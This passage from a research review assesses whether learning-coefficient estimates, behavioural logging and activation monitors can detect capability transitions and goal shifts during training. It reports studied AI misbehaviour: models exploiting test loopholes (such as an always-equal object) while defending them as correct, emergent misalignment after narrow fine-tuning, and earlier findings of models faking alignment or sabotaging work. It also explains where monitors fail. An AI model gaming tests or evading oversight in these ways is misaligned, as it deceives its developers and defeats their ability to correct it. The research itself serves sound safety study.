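Howe's forecasts relied on a known precursor, but nobody knows a precursor for most worrying abilities. The LLC can be used without one, which makes it attractive for a frontier run where the important changes may be new. Three studies have applied it, or a closely related measure, to models of a billion parameters or more. None reports a previously unknown transition. They mainly examine whether the measurements are still meaningful at this size.

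### Measurements up to 9 billion parameters

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated the LLC of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. No true values exist for such models, so the team compared the estimates with how well each checkpoint tolerates compression. A checkpoint with a low LLC should be less affected by imprecise parameters. The team rounded every parameter to one of a limited set of values and found the smallest set that kept the loss within 0.5 nats of the original. The size of this set rose with the LLC, and the relationship was close to linear over a large part of training (*R*² = 0.98).

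That figure overstates the support for the LLC, because both quantities rise steadily during training, and any two such quantities will correlate closely. Plotting compressibility against the training step gave curves much like those from plotting it against the LLC. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's compressibility also seemed to level off late in training, while its LLC kept rising, when it was compressed by a different method that replaces large matrices with products of smaller ones.

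The size of the estimates is also a problem. According to the paper's theory, the number of bits needed to store each parameter is roughly

$$b\approx\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

where *d* is the number of parameters and ε is the tolerated rise in loss. The estimated LLCs are in the hundreds. For 6.9 billion parameters, an LLC of 300 and a tolerance of 0.5 nats, the formula gives about 0.00000004 bits. The LLC would have to rise by 6.9 billion to add a single bit per parameter. The formula leaves out constants and describes very small tolerances, so nobody should expect it to give the right total, but it can't explain why an LLC that changes by a few hundred goes with a visible change in compressibility. Urdshals and colleagues themselves list unrealistic values for large networks among the method's serious problems.

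In every model above 70 million parameters, the LLC rose smoothly throughout the measured period. But that period began too late to include the formation of induction heads, the best-known transition in language models. Measurement began at step 2,000, which is about 4.2 billion tokens into training because Pythia models process about 2.1 million tokens per step. Howe found that Pythia models up to 410 million parameters learned to copy between 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens, and Aoyama and colleagues found that model size makes little difference to the timing. The study therefore can't show whether the LLC of a billion-parameter model responds when induction heads form.

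*Patterning in Practice* studied the largest model so far, measuring susceptibilities in a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores answers to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train other models. This one tended to prefer long, heavily formatted answers even when they were wrong. The team sampled parameter settings around the trained model and estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training examples would affect the model's loss on a benchmark. They then reweighted the examples to reduce the bias and retrained the model.

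On questions where style points towards the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five seeds. It fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where style points towards the right answer, leaving overall accuracy about the same. A simpler reweighting based only on answer length did much worse. The samples evidently contained useful information about the training data, although the team chose its settings partly using the benchmarks it then reported. The study measured susceptibilities only at the end of training, so it could not have detected a transition.

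### A circuit to compare with the geometry

To test whether such measurements follow the formation of a mechanism, researchers need a large model with a mechanism they have identified in some other way. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026), Ji, Wang and Sun ran this test on Pythia-1B. They used all 154 public checkpoints and treated each attention head and each MLP (the part of a layer that processes each position on its own) as a separate component. The model has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components.

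The model's task was to close nested brackets of four types. In a string such as "( [ ]", the next closing bracket must be round, because the square pair is already complete. A simple algorithm solves the task by keeping a stack, a list of the brackets still open, so the researchers knew what the model should track at each position.

Pythia-1B learned to match brackets gradually and only partly. At the end of training, its top prediction was the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time. Because the learning was gradual, this case is a useful test of whether geometry and mechanism develop together, but not of whether the LLC can detect an abrupt change.

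Ji, Wang and Sun identified the circuit without using any measure of geometry. They removed components one at a time by setting their outputs to zero, restored components to a damaged model until it recovered most of its ability, and traced what the important ones read and wrote. They ended up with 26 components in five stages:

1. The first layer's MLP and its eight heads encode each bracket.
2. Five MLPs and three heads in the following layers update the stack.
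3. Five later heads look up which type of bracket has to close next.
4. One MLP converts this type into a closing bracket.
5. Three MLPs near the output adjust the final prediction.

They erased the stack information from the components that write it, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Erasing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%, so the circuit depends on this information.

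### What they measured in place of the usual LLC

Mid-training checkpoints aren't minima of the training loss, which makes the standard estimate hard to interpret. Ji, Wang and Sun avoided this problem by measuring how far an altered model's predictions are from the checkpoint's. This distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero at the checkpoint and can't be negative, so every checkpoint is a minimum of it.

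They altered one component at a time with random noise, scaled so that *r* = 0.1 changes a typical weight by 10% of its size. The average divergence is then approximately

$$\bar K(r)\approx r^2A+r^4B$$

*A* is half the Fisher trace, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. *B* describes how the divergence departs from a simple parabola. The researchers accepted only alterations that left the model's behaviour almost unchanged, with a divergence of at most 0.02 nats and at most small changes in loss and accuracy. At *r* = 0.1, every sample met these conditions for 88.5% of the combinations of component and checkpoint they examined in detail, compared with only 18% at *r* = 0.4.

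Within these limits, the LLC estimate is almost entirely determined by ordinary curvature:

$$q\approx\frac12\sum_i\frac{\tau r^2\mu_i}{1+\tau r^2\mu_i}$$

Here μᵢ is the curvature in direction *i*, τ plays the role of *n*β, and 1/*r*² is the localisation strength. When τ*r*² is small, the estimate is proportional to the Fisher trace. When τ*r*² is large, each well-constrained direction adds nearly one half, so the estimate counts directions, which is closer to what the LLC is supposed to do. In the cases they checked with τ*r*² = 10,000, the part beyond curvature was typically 0.03% of the estimate.

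This count doesn't converge as τ*r*² grows. Raising τ*r*² from 10,000 to a million increased the count about 15-fold, because there was always another group of weakly constrained directions to include. A monitor could still compare counts made with the same settings, but there's no natural setting that would define a component's LLC.

### How closely geometry followed the circuit

At the end of training, ranking the 144 components by estimated LLC gave roughly the same order as ranking them by the effect of removing them, with a rank correlation of 0.64. These estimates came from a sampler that corrects its numerical errors. For brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. The researchers hadn't identified the circuit the model uses there, so part of the drop may come from a mismatch between the two tasks. The drop still matters for monitoring, because developers of a frontier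 model would mostly measure the LLC on natural text.

For a monitor, the more relevant result is the correlation between changes in a component's Fisher trace and changes in its causal effect from one checkpoint to the next. The median correlation was 0.51 after adjusting for the model's loss, weight size and training step, and the correlation was positive for 97% of the components. This would be encouraging if it meant that each component's geometry changed with that component's own role.

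Most of the 0.51 correlation reflects a trend that the whole model shares. When Ji, Wang and Sun replaced each component's causal effect with the median effect across the model, the correlation was still 0.50. When they used the effect of another component chosen at random, it fell to 0.26. For 82% of components, the component's own effect matched better than another's. A sudden change in one component's Fisher trace would therefore be a reason to examine the model, but only weak evidence that this component had begun to perform a new function.

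The count of constrained directions follows individual components more closely. Its changes had a correlation of 0.40 with the component's own effect and only 0.13 with the model-wide median. But the correlation with the component's own effect was 0.47 outside the circuit and only 0.09 for the 26 components inside it that carry out the task. The researchers attribute this to these 26 components growing stronger along directions that were already constrained, which increases the Fisher trace but leaves the count unchanged. For the same reason, the count could miss a dangerous ability that develops by strengthening an existing mechanism.

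Redundancy also makes the Fisher trace a poor measure of the heads' combined effect. The eight heads in the first layer do similar work, so removing one does little harm while removing all eight does a great deal. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of the effects of removing each head alone, but only 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing all eight together.

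The source of a change is also hard to identify. A component's Fisher trace depends on its own weights, the layers that supply its input and the layers that use its output. By combining parts of neighbouring checkpoints, the team attributed 21% of the changes to the component's own weights, 35% to earlier parts of the network and 44% to later ones. A component can therefore set off an alarm without changing much itself.

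One other measurement did follow individual components closely. It scales a component's output up and down by a fraction of a percent and measures the effect on the predictions. The results had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the effect of removing the component. This is less surprising than it sounds, since scaling the output slightly is a very mild version of removing it. The measurement takes only a few passes through the model and no sampling chains, but it requires an existing test for the ability, whereas the LLC was supposed to work without one.

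### Samples that leave the neighbourhood

Ji, Wang and Sun also ran the usual sampler, SGLD, on every component at every checkpoint. Its chains moved each weight by several times the weight's typical size and changed the model's predictions. They say this also happens under standard settings. When they made the pull towards the checkpoint strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the prior, which is the random noise the pull would produce if the loss had no influence.

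Some arithmetic shows why both problems occur. Suppose a typical weight is 0.02, a common starting value in language models. Urdshals and colleagues used a localisation strength of 300, which by itself lets a weight typically move by 1/√300, or about 0.058, nearly three times its size. The strength of 50,000 in *Patterning in Practice* lets it move by about 0.0045, less than a quarter of its size.

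Even that may be too much when all the weights move at once. At the final checkpoint, the values of *A* for 33 of Pythia-1B's components add up to about 4.7. If independent noise alters all 33, the average divergence reaches 0.02 nats at an *r* of √(0.02/4.7), or about 0.065. Keeping a typical weight of 0.02 within 6.5% of its value would take a localisation strength of roughly 590,000, about 2,000 times what Urdshals and colleagues used.

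At that strength, the loss barely affects where the samples go. The sampler weights each parameter setting by exp(−*n*β*K*), where *K* is the rise in loss from the checkpoint. With an *n*β of 30, a setting that is 0.02 nats worse than the checkpoint has a weight of exp(−0.6), or 0.55, so it is still more than half as likely as it would be without any penalty. The estimate then measures how much random noise raises the loss on average. That is a valid measurement, but it can be made by adding the noise directly, without running the chains.

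Raising *n*β would restore the loss's influence on the samples, but it makes the chains hard to run. Ji, Wang and Sun tried values up to a million on seven components, using exact gradients and error correction. The chains mostly failed their diagnostics at *n*β of 100,000 or more, because a few very steep directions forced the sampler to take steps so small that it hardly moved in the others. At lower values the chains passed, but the loss had little influence on the samples.

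The loss in their ordinary SGLD chains hadn't levelled off either. In 90.5% of cases, the average loss rose from the first half of the samples they kept to the second, so the estimates depended partly on when the chains stopped.

### Why the estimates might still be useful

A monitor needs a number that changes when something important changes in the model and otherwise stays fairly steady, even if that number isn't the true LLC. An estimate can therefore still be useful when the sampled copies stray far from the checkpoint. For the small language model in Hoogland and colleagues' study, the sampled copies had lost most of what the model had learned, but several stage boundaries still matched changes in its behaviour.

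Some results from Pythia-1B also suggest that relative comparisons can hold even when the absolute values are arbitrary. SGLD estimates averaged over whole chains were typically about half as large as those averaged over the last 60 samples, but the ranking of components was almost identical, with a correlation of 0.994.

The SGLD estimates also followed one internal development that none of the strictly local measurements did. The model learned to represent the distance back to the last unclosed bracket, and a linear readout recovered this distance more accurately as training went on. Across checkpoints, the median correlation between a component's SGLD estimate and the readout's accuracy was 0.71, or 0.59 after removing the shared trend over time. But the correlation between their changes from one checkpoint to the next was only 0.05. The estimates followed the broad course of learning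 but gave almost no indication of when it sped up, which is the information a monitor for transitions needs.

The results from the reward model are the best evidence that sampling at this scale can be useful in practice, because the researchers acted on the measurements and the retrained model changed in the intended direction. The retrained model also did much worse on harmless questions that sound dangerous. The researchers traced this side effect to 2,112 training examples in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and restoring those examples to their normal weight removed about two thirds of the damage. Retraining tests whether the samples contain information about the data, but not whether an LLC curve would show a new ability forming.

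Several of the people who developed these methods worked on the compression and reward-model studies. Both studies came out before Ji, Wang and Sun's paper, but they already concede much of its criticism. *Patterning in Practice* acknowledges that theory gives little control over how its samples relate to the intended distribution. Urdshals and colleagues say that the theoretical status of SGLD-based estimates is unclear. They compare only checkpoints of the same model with the same settings, on the hypothesis that errors from the choice of temperature don't distort such comparisons. A monitor would rely on the same hypothesis, which someone could test by measuring the same checkpoints at several temperatures and seeing whether the estimates rise and fall at the same points in training.

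### What it would cost

With the settings Hoogland and colleagues used for their small language model, one estimate of the learning coefficient takes 20 chains of 200 steps, each step on 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 410 million tokens in total. A sampling step uses about as much compute per token as a training step, so 1,000 estimates would use about as much compute as training on 410 billion tokens. That would add 2.7% to the compute for a 15-trillion-token training run.

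With the same settings, estimating the learning coefficient across the small model's training took about 200 GPU-hours, while the training took 6. The training run used only 5 billion tokens, so a single estimate took 8% as much compute as the entire run, and the team measured about 500 checkpoints. Together, the estimates would take about 40 times as much compute as training, close to the 33 times implied by the reported hours. Monitoring a frontier run seems to need relatively little compute because the run is so long and the calculation assumes that an estimate needs no more tokens in a larger model.

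For models of a billion parameters or more, Urdshals and colleagues ran four chains of 100 steps, with 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, or 26 million tokens in total. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 data-centre GPU.

Those chains may well be too short. To keep sampling stable, the team cut the step size from 10⁻³ for the smallest model to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest. The pull towards the checkpoint takes roughly 2/(εγ) steps to have its full effect, where ε is the step size and γ the localisation strength. With a γ of 300, this is about 7 steps for the smallest model and 2,200 for the largest, whose chains ran for only 100 steps. The 2,200 is only a rough estimate, because the sampler also adjusts the step size for each parameter, which could make up for some of the difference. But if the chains are too short, even comparisons between checkpoints become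 unreliable.

The next table shows how quickly the bill grows under other assumptions. Each row supposes 1,000 estimates during a run of 15 trillion tokens.

| Assumption | Tokens per estimate | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Settings for Pythia-6.9B | 26 million | 0.2% |
| Settings for the 3-million-parameter model | 410 million | 2.7% |
| The same, with chains 10 times as long | 4.1 billion | 27% |
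| The same, measuring 144 components separately | 59 billion | 390% |
| The same, with chain length growing as the square root of model size, up to 300 billion parameters | 130 billion | 860% |

Nobody knows how chain length has to grow with model size, so the square root in the last row is only an illustration. If chain length did grow that way, a developer who set aside 3% for estimates would get three or four in the whole run, far too few to find a transition.

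Identifying what changed in a model takes much more compute than detecting that something changed. Computing the susceptibilities for one checkpoint of the 9-billion-parameter reward model took about 2,000 B200 GPU-hours, because the team had to compute the loss on all 74,508 training examples at each of 400 samples. Doing this for 1,000 checkpoints would take about 2 million GPU-hours.

Developers might be able to use detailed measurements on a small model to decide what to look for in a larger one with the same design. The example weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in models of 2 billion and 27 billion parameters from the same family, by 16.0 and 13.6 percentage points on the hard questions. They reduced it by only 2.8 points in a model from a different family. The study offers no evidence on whether measurements on a small model could also predict the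 timing of a transition in a larger one.

### Other things that move the curve

Even with a perfect sampler, the LLC curve of a large run would be hard to interpret, because many things change at once and their effects on the LLC can cancel out or merge into a smooth rise. The smooth curves of the larger Pythia models could mean that few transitions took place after step 2,000 or that many overlapped. In the small language model, the LLC fell by 1.57 before induction heads formed. In a model with an LLC of 300, a change that size would be about 0.5% of the total, and sampling noise could easily hide it. Measuring components separately may not help much, because their Fisher traces moved closely together in Pythia-1B, with a median correlation of 0.91 between pairs of components over training.

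Checkpoint spacing sets another limit. After step 512, Pythia's public checkpoints are at step 1,000 and then every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens apart. The sudden improvement in copying that Howe found falls between steps 512 and 1,000, a stretch of about 1 billion tokens. Spreading 1,000 estimates evenly over 15 trillion tokens would put them 15 billion tokens apart, so a change as fast as that one could start and finish between two measurements. Choosing which checkpoints to measure with a signal that takes less compute to calculate would help, but someone has to pick that signal in advance.

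The learning rate can change the LLC estimate even when the model gains no new ability, since higher rates tend to go with lower estimates. In large runs, the learning rate usually rises at the start and falls towards the end, so the LLC estimate might rise late in training only because the learning rate is falling. To check, a developer could branch off a short run from a checkpoint before the rise, hold the learning rate constant and see whether the estimate still rises.

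Weights also grow or shrink during training, but SGLD adds noise of the same absolute size throughout, which disturbs a model less if its weights have grown. Urdshals and colleagues saw signs of this when they added random noise to Pythia models. Checkpoints with higher LLCs generally tolerated less noise when it was proportional to each weight, as expected. The pattern was less clear with noise of a fixed size, which they think is probably because the weights had changed in size. In Pythia-1B, the curves for the same components differed noticeably depending on whether noise was measured relative to the current weights or the final ones.

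Changes in the data have a more direct effect, because an LLC is always relative to a dataset. Suppose the sampled copies of a model have an average loss 2 nats higher than the model's own on code and 1 nat higher on ordinary text. With an *n*β of 30 and 20% code in the data, the estimate is 30 × (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1), or 36. If the developer raises the share of code to 40% and the sampler draws the same copies, the estimate rises to 42, although the model hasn't changed. Using a fixed dataset for every estimate avoids this jump. But the model will then train on data that the estimates leave out, and a new ability may come from those data.

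The problem is greater after pretraining, when developers train the model on examples of good answers or reward it for completing tasks. Urdshals and colleagues say their framework doesn't yet explain the abilities that models gain during this stage.

Mixture-of-experts models raise a different difficulty. Many of their layers contain a large set of small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A slight change to the router's parameters can send a token to a different expert and make the loss jump, whereas the theory behind the LLC assumes that the loss varies smoothly with the parameters. Noise added by the sampler could also send tokens to experts that never learned to handle them, so the estimate would partly measure how sensitive the routing is to noise. Experts that receive few tokens would be hard to measure with small batches. The Pythia and Gemma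 models in these studies send every token through the whole network, so they provide no evidence about these problems.

Finally, developers usually do a frontier run only once, so they can't check which bumps in the LLC curve come back with another seed. Some bumps come from faults in training. At step 90,000, the 14-million-parameter Pythia model had a very large estimated LLC. Urdshals and colleagues attribute this to suspected instability, and they excluded that checkpoint from most of their comparisons. An alarm based on the LLC would probably have gone off there, and somebody would have had to work out that the cause was a problem with the run and not a new ability forming.

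Developers would therefore have to calibrate the monitor on smaller runs, including blocked ones, and hope that the results carry over. A useful first step would be to retrain Pythia-1B for its first 2,000 steps with several seeds, save checkpoints every few steps, and see whether the LLC changes as the induction heads form. Each run would be less than 2% as long as the original. If the LLC didn't detectably change during such a large transition, whose timing researchers already know, they would have little reason to rely on it to detect unknown ones.

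## Whether a change of goals would show

When a model learns to copy, add or match brackets, its performance on that task improves, so a suitable test can detect the change. But a change in the model's goals may not affect its performance on any of its training tasks.

Nobody can read a model's goals directly, so a monitor needs a definition of a goal shift based on behaviour. Before the run, the developers choose situations where different goals would lead to different actions and the model can take any of those actions. A goal shift has occurred if the model's choices in these situations change consistently from serving one outcome to serving another. This can happen without any change in training performance.

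*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* studies a simulated mouse that moves around an 11-by-11 grid and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. If the cheese is always in the top-left corner during training, a mouse that heads for the cheese and a mouse that heads for the corner earn the same reward. The two behave differently only when the cheese is elsewhere. In earlier research that the paper cites, mice trained this way kept going to the corner, an outcome known as goal misgeneralisation.

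### Why training curves can miss it

Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in one training episode out of 1,000, and a mouse that heads for the corner in that episode loses a full point. The average reward then differs by only 0.001 between the two goals. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, it takes about a million episodes to measure the average precisely enough to notice. If the cheese is always in the corner, no amount of training data will reveal the difference. Logging the loss for narrow groups of examples can uncover a hidden skill, but it can't help in this case because the data has no episodes with the cheese outside the corner.

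Behaviour can also change after the reward has stopped moving. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) describes a model that answered biomedical questions and earned its reward from an automatic checker. The reward levelled off near step 50. The answers became much shorter near step 60, the model stopped using its search tool near step 110, and it began drifting into other languages near step 140. With a weaker checker, none of this happened. The reward curve showed none of these later changes, but logging answer length, searches and language would have revealed each one.

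A rising reward can be equally misleading. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's accuracy collapsed late in training while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to produce wrong answers that the grading model accepted. Mixing in correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Besides reward, developers usually watch how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the model it started from. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that this measure can also look normal while quality falls.

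These are cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task. A model can do this without a broader change of goals, but these cases show that the main curves of a training run can look healthy while the model stops doing what its developers wanted.

### Defining the LLC for a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, the results are scored, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The usual free energy formula doesn't cover this, because it applies when each parameter setting assigns a probability to the data, and a reward isn't a probability. The model's own actions also determine what data it gets.

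*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* extends the theory by replacing the loss with regret, the gap between the best possible average reward and the reward the model actually earns on average. It weights each parameter setting *w* in proportion to exp(−*n*β*G*ₙ(*w*)), multiplied by a prior, where *n* is the number of episodes and *G*ₙ estimates the regret:

$$G_n(w)=\frac{1}{n}\big(r_1g_1+r_2g_2+\dots+r_ng_n\big)$$

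Here *g*ᵢ is the regret of episode *i*. An earlier version of the model produced the episode, and the factor *r*ᵢ corrects for this. The factor is the probability of the episode under the parameters *w* divided by its probability under the earlier version's parameters.

With this change, the paper proves the familiar free energy formula with regret in place of loss. The proof assumes that no episode can earn more than the best policy (rule for choosing actions) would earn on average from the same starting point. This assumption holds in a maze where every action has a fixed result, provided that the network can represent an optimal policy. It can fail when luck affects the reward, as with noisy ratings. Applying the formula to policies that are only locally optimal also requires checking a further condition.

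The correction factor would be a problem for language models. If a change in parameters makes each token of a 1,000-token answer 1% more likely, the factor is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, so a few answers could dominate the estimate. Generating new answers from every sampled copy of the model would avoid this, but would take much more compute.

The formula describes an idealised learner, and the paper leaves open how closely ordinary reinforcement learning follows it.

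### Can the LLC separate goals that earn the same reward?

Two solutions can have the same loss but different LLCs. For example, the loss *w*₁²*w*₂⁴ is zero wherever *w*₁ or *w*₂ is zero, but the LLC is 1/2 where only *w*₁ is zero and 1/4 where only *w*₂ is zero. In the maze, a mouse that always moves up and left can ignore the cheese, while a mouse that seeks the cheese has to work out where it is. Locating the cheese probably requires more parameters to have precise values, so the cheese-seeker should have a higher LLC even if the cheese is always in the corner.

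If the rewards are equal, the difference in free energy is the difference in LLC multiplied by log *n*. With an LLC difference of 10 and 10,000 episodes, the free energy difference is about 92, which would give an ideal learner an overwhelming preference for the simpler goal. This is the theoretical reason to expect goals to show up in the LLC.

It has two weaknesses as a basis for a warning. An ideal learner would favour the simpler goal from the start, so the formula predicts a switch during training only if the more complex goal earns slightly more. The switch then comes at the number of episodes *n*\* that satisfies

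$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*}=\frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

where δλ is the difference in LLC and δ*G* is the difference in regret. With an LLC difference of 200, a regret difference of 0.01 puts the switch at about 250,000 episodes, and a difference of 0.001 puts it at about 3 million. Until then, the learner prefers the simpler goal, even if it is the wrong one. The paper suggests that this could explain some cases of misalignment.

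The other weakness is that different goals don't have to have different LLCs. Let *s* be 1 when the cheese is in the corner and 0 when it is elsewhere, and let *a* + *bs* be the strength of the mouse's tendency to go to the corner. If the cheese is always in the corner during training and the ideal strength is 1, the loss is

$$L=(1-a-b)^2$$

A mouse with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 always heads for the corner, while one with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 does so only when the cheese is there. Both have a loss of zero and an LLC of 1/2, and so does every mixture in which *a* and *b* add up to 1. Training could therefore move the mouse from one goal to the other without changing the loss or the LLC at any point.

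### How large the difference would have to be

The maze experiments give an idea of how much noise a monitor would face. In the main set, the cheese was in the corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The researchers estimated the LLC in 25 runs, at several checkpoints in each phase of training:

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
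| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Heads for the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The move from phase 2 to phase 3 is a change of goal by the definition above. The LLC rose quickly, but the regret dropped at the same time, so a reward curve would have shown the change too. The paper reports no sign of the LLC rising first. With some combinations of settings, training skipped the corner-seeking phase.

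The reward curve can't distinguish goals that earn the same reward, so the LLC would have to. If a monitor compared a new run with earlier runs in phase 3 and raised an alarm at two standard deviations from their mean, the LLC would have to move by about 170, most of the 203-unit gap between phases 2 and 3. With 25 runs for each goal, a difference of about 47 between the averages would be statistically significant, but someone with only one run can't average. Comparing a run with its own past should reduce the noise, because part of the spread comes from lasting differences between runs.

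The LLC also drifts when the goal stays the same. In every run it fell gradually during phase 3, although the policy hardly changed. The researchers think training was simplifying how the model represented the same behaviour. A shift to a simpler goal with equal reward should also lower the LLC, so an alarm set to catch such a shift could go off in ordinary runs where the goal hasn't changed.

### Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

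In language models, the closest thing to a sudden goal shift is emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, can make a model misbehave on many subjects even when the harmful examples cover only one. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. On 168 prompts about other subjects, the models gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time.

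The same study measured how much fine-tuning had raised the probability of fixed misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. For each model, the relative probability of the misaligned answer rose in at least 49 of 50 pairs. This score is continuous, so developers could log it at every checkpoint to check whether an apparent jump is real. But the answers all came from the medical model, so the score might miss forms of misalignment that other training produces.

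Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether anything inside the model marks the change. Turner and colleagues had reported in 2025 that a small adapter, a set of extra weights trained while the rest of the model stays fixed, went through a sharp transition as misalignment emerged. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They measured how sharply the adapter's path through parameter space turned at each step:

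$$\cos\left(v_{t+5}-v_t,\;v_{t-5}-v_t\right)$$

Here *v*ₜ is the adapter's weight vector at step *t*. The result is −1 if the path is straight and +1 if it doubles back on itself.

The path turned suddenly at about step 200 of the first risky phase, but not in either of the later phases. During the safe phase, the share of misaligned answers fell steeply after only about 40 examples, and a monitor that relied on such turns would have missed that change. The first phase also left little time for an early warning, because misaligned answers became common as soon as the risky training began.

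The speed of the recovery was misleading. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After training on the safe answers, the model seemed immune to further risky training, but this immunity disappeared once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths. Their behavioural measure was also all-or-nothing, which can exaggerate a jump. A judge model scored each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 and was reasonably coherent.

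It is unclear how often training could lead a language model to equally good solutions with different goals. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one fine-tuning task to look for runs that fitted the training data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong examples. Such solutions may still exist, but ordinary training may rarely reach them.

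Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on those questions afterwards. Developers could use this to predict where misalignment is likely to appear, but not when it would appear during the run.

### What changes before reward hacking

Reward hacking offers better evidence of an early internal change. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to solve programming problems. The model's reward was the share of tests its program passed, but the tests had three loopholes. For example, a program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded. A complete set of tests, not used in training, measured whether the programs worked.

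By the end of training, the model passed 86% of the flawed tests but only 12% of the complete ones, down from a peak of 49% near step 100. At each checkpoint, the researchers also showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how a wrong program could pass. Two other language models graded the replies.

| Event | Approximate step |
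|---|---|
| Model can assess whether a program is correct | 27 |
| Model can predict whether the tests will accept it | 47 |
| Model can explain how to exploit the tests | 103 |
| Model does all three for 35% of the exploiting programs | 124 |
| Model exploits the tests in at least 25% of its own attempts | 164 |

The combined score therefore gave about 40 steps of warning, or 24% of the time it took to reach sustained hacking. It also helped predict later hacking better than the current hacking rate did alone. Among checkpoints where the model was hacking less than 5% of the time, the hacking rate twenty steps later was 5% for those with low combined scores and 37% for those with high scores.

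Beigi and colleagues call the 35% threshold descriptive, so this isn't yet a forecast with a rule fixed beforehand. Their activation measurements are more clearly retrospective, because they built them from the model at step 200. These measurements detected the same three abilities slightly earlier, at steps 22, 43 and 96. Removing the corresponding directions from the model's activations cut hacking by 26 percentage points and hardly affected ordinary coding ability, so the directions do seem to play a part in the hacking.

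The questions measure what the model knows about the loopholes, not whether it intends to use them. At about step 180, the researchers switched one copy of the model to the complete tests. Its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its combined score stayed above 70%, so an alarm based on the score would have stayed on. That would be a false alarm if the alarm was meant to detect hacking under the current tests, but correct if it was meant to detect readiness to hack when a loophole returns. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests, sustained hacking resumed within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

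One result is especially close to a goal shift with no change in reward. At step 40, the model submitted the object that equals anything and reasoned as if this were a proper solution. At step 140, it submitted the same exploit but acknowledged that the exploit didn't solve the problem. Both submissions passed the tests. Of a fixed set of exploiting programs, the model defended 82% as correct at step 40 and 14% at step 200. The written reasoning may not fully reflect how the model makes its decisions, but a monitor that recorded only programs and rewards would have missed this change.

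Hacking may also accompany wider changes in behaviour. According to Beigi and colleagues, several earlier studies, including one by MacDiarmid and colleagues from 2025, found that models trained on exploitable coding tasks later pretended to be aligned or sabotaged unrelated work. In their own experiment, the combined score rose about 45 steps before misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding became more common. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.87 across checkpoints, although both rise during training.

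### Monitors for a named trait or failure

All these measurements depend on someone having decided what to look for. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and others introduced in 2025, make that step fairly easy for character traits. The analyst describes a trait such as sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), then prompts the model to produce some answers that show the trait and some that show its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average internal activations in the two cases:

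$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{opposite}}$$

Projecting later activations onto this vector shows whether the model is moving towards the trait. Barez and colleagues report that personality changes during fine-tuning correlate strongly with movement along the vector. Analysts can also project the training data onto the vector before fine-tuning to find examples likely to cause the trait.

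Unlike the progress measures for grokking, a persona vector doesn't have to come from the finished model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for four traits at 17 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and adding these early vectors to the finished model's activations still strengthened the traits. However, the vectors kept changing, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, so a monitor would need to update its vectors regularly.

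This also suggests that some changes of character involve no new structure. If the direction for malice has existed since early pretraining, fine-tuning may only have to make the model use it more. A method that looks for new structure could miss this change, while a persona vector could detect it if someone was already tracking malice.

The signal may also be gradual. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fine-tuned separate models on data with increasing shares of reward-hacking examples. The score from an activation-based monitor rose fairly smoothly with the share, though it levelled off in one of the three model families. These were finished models rather than checkpoints of one run, but a monitor designed to detect a sudden jump might detect a gradual change too late.

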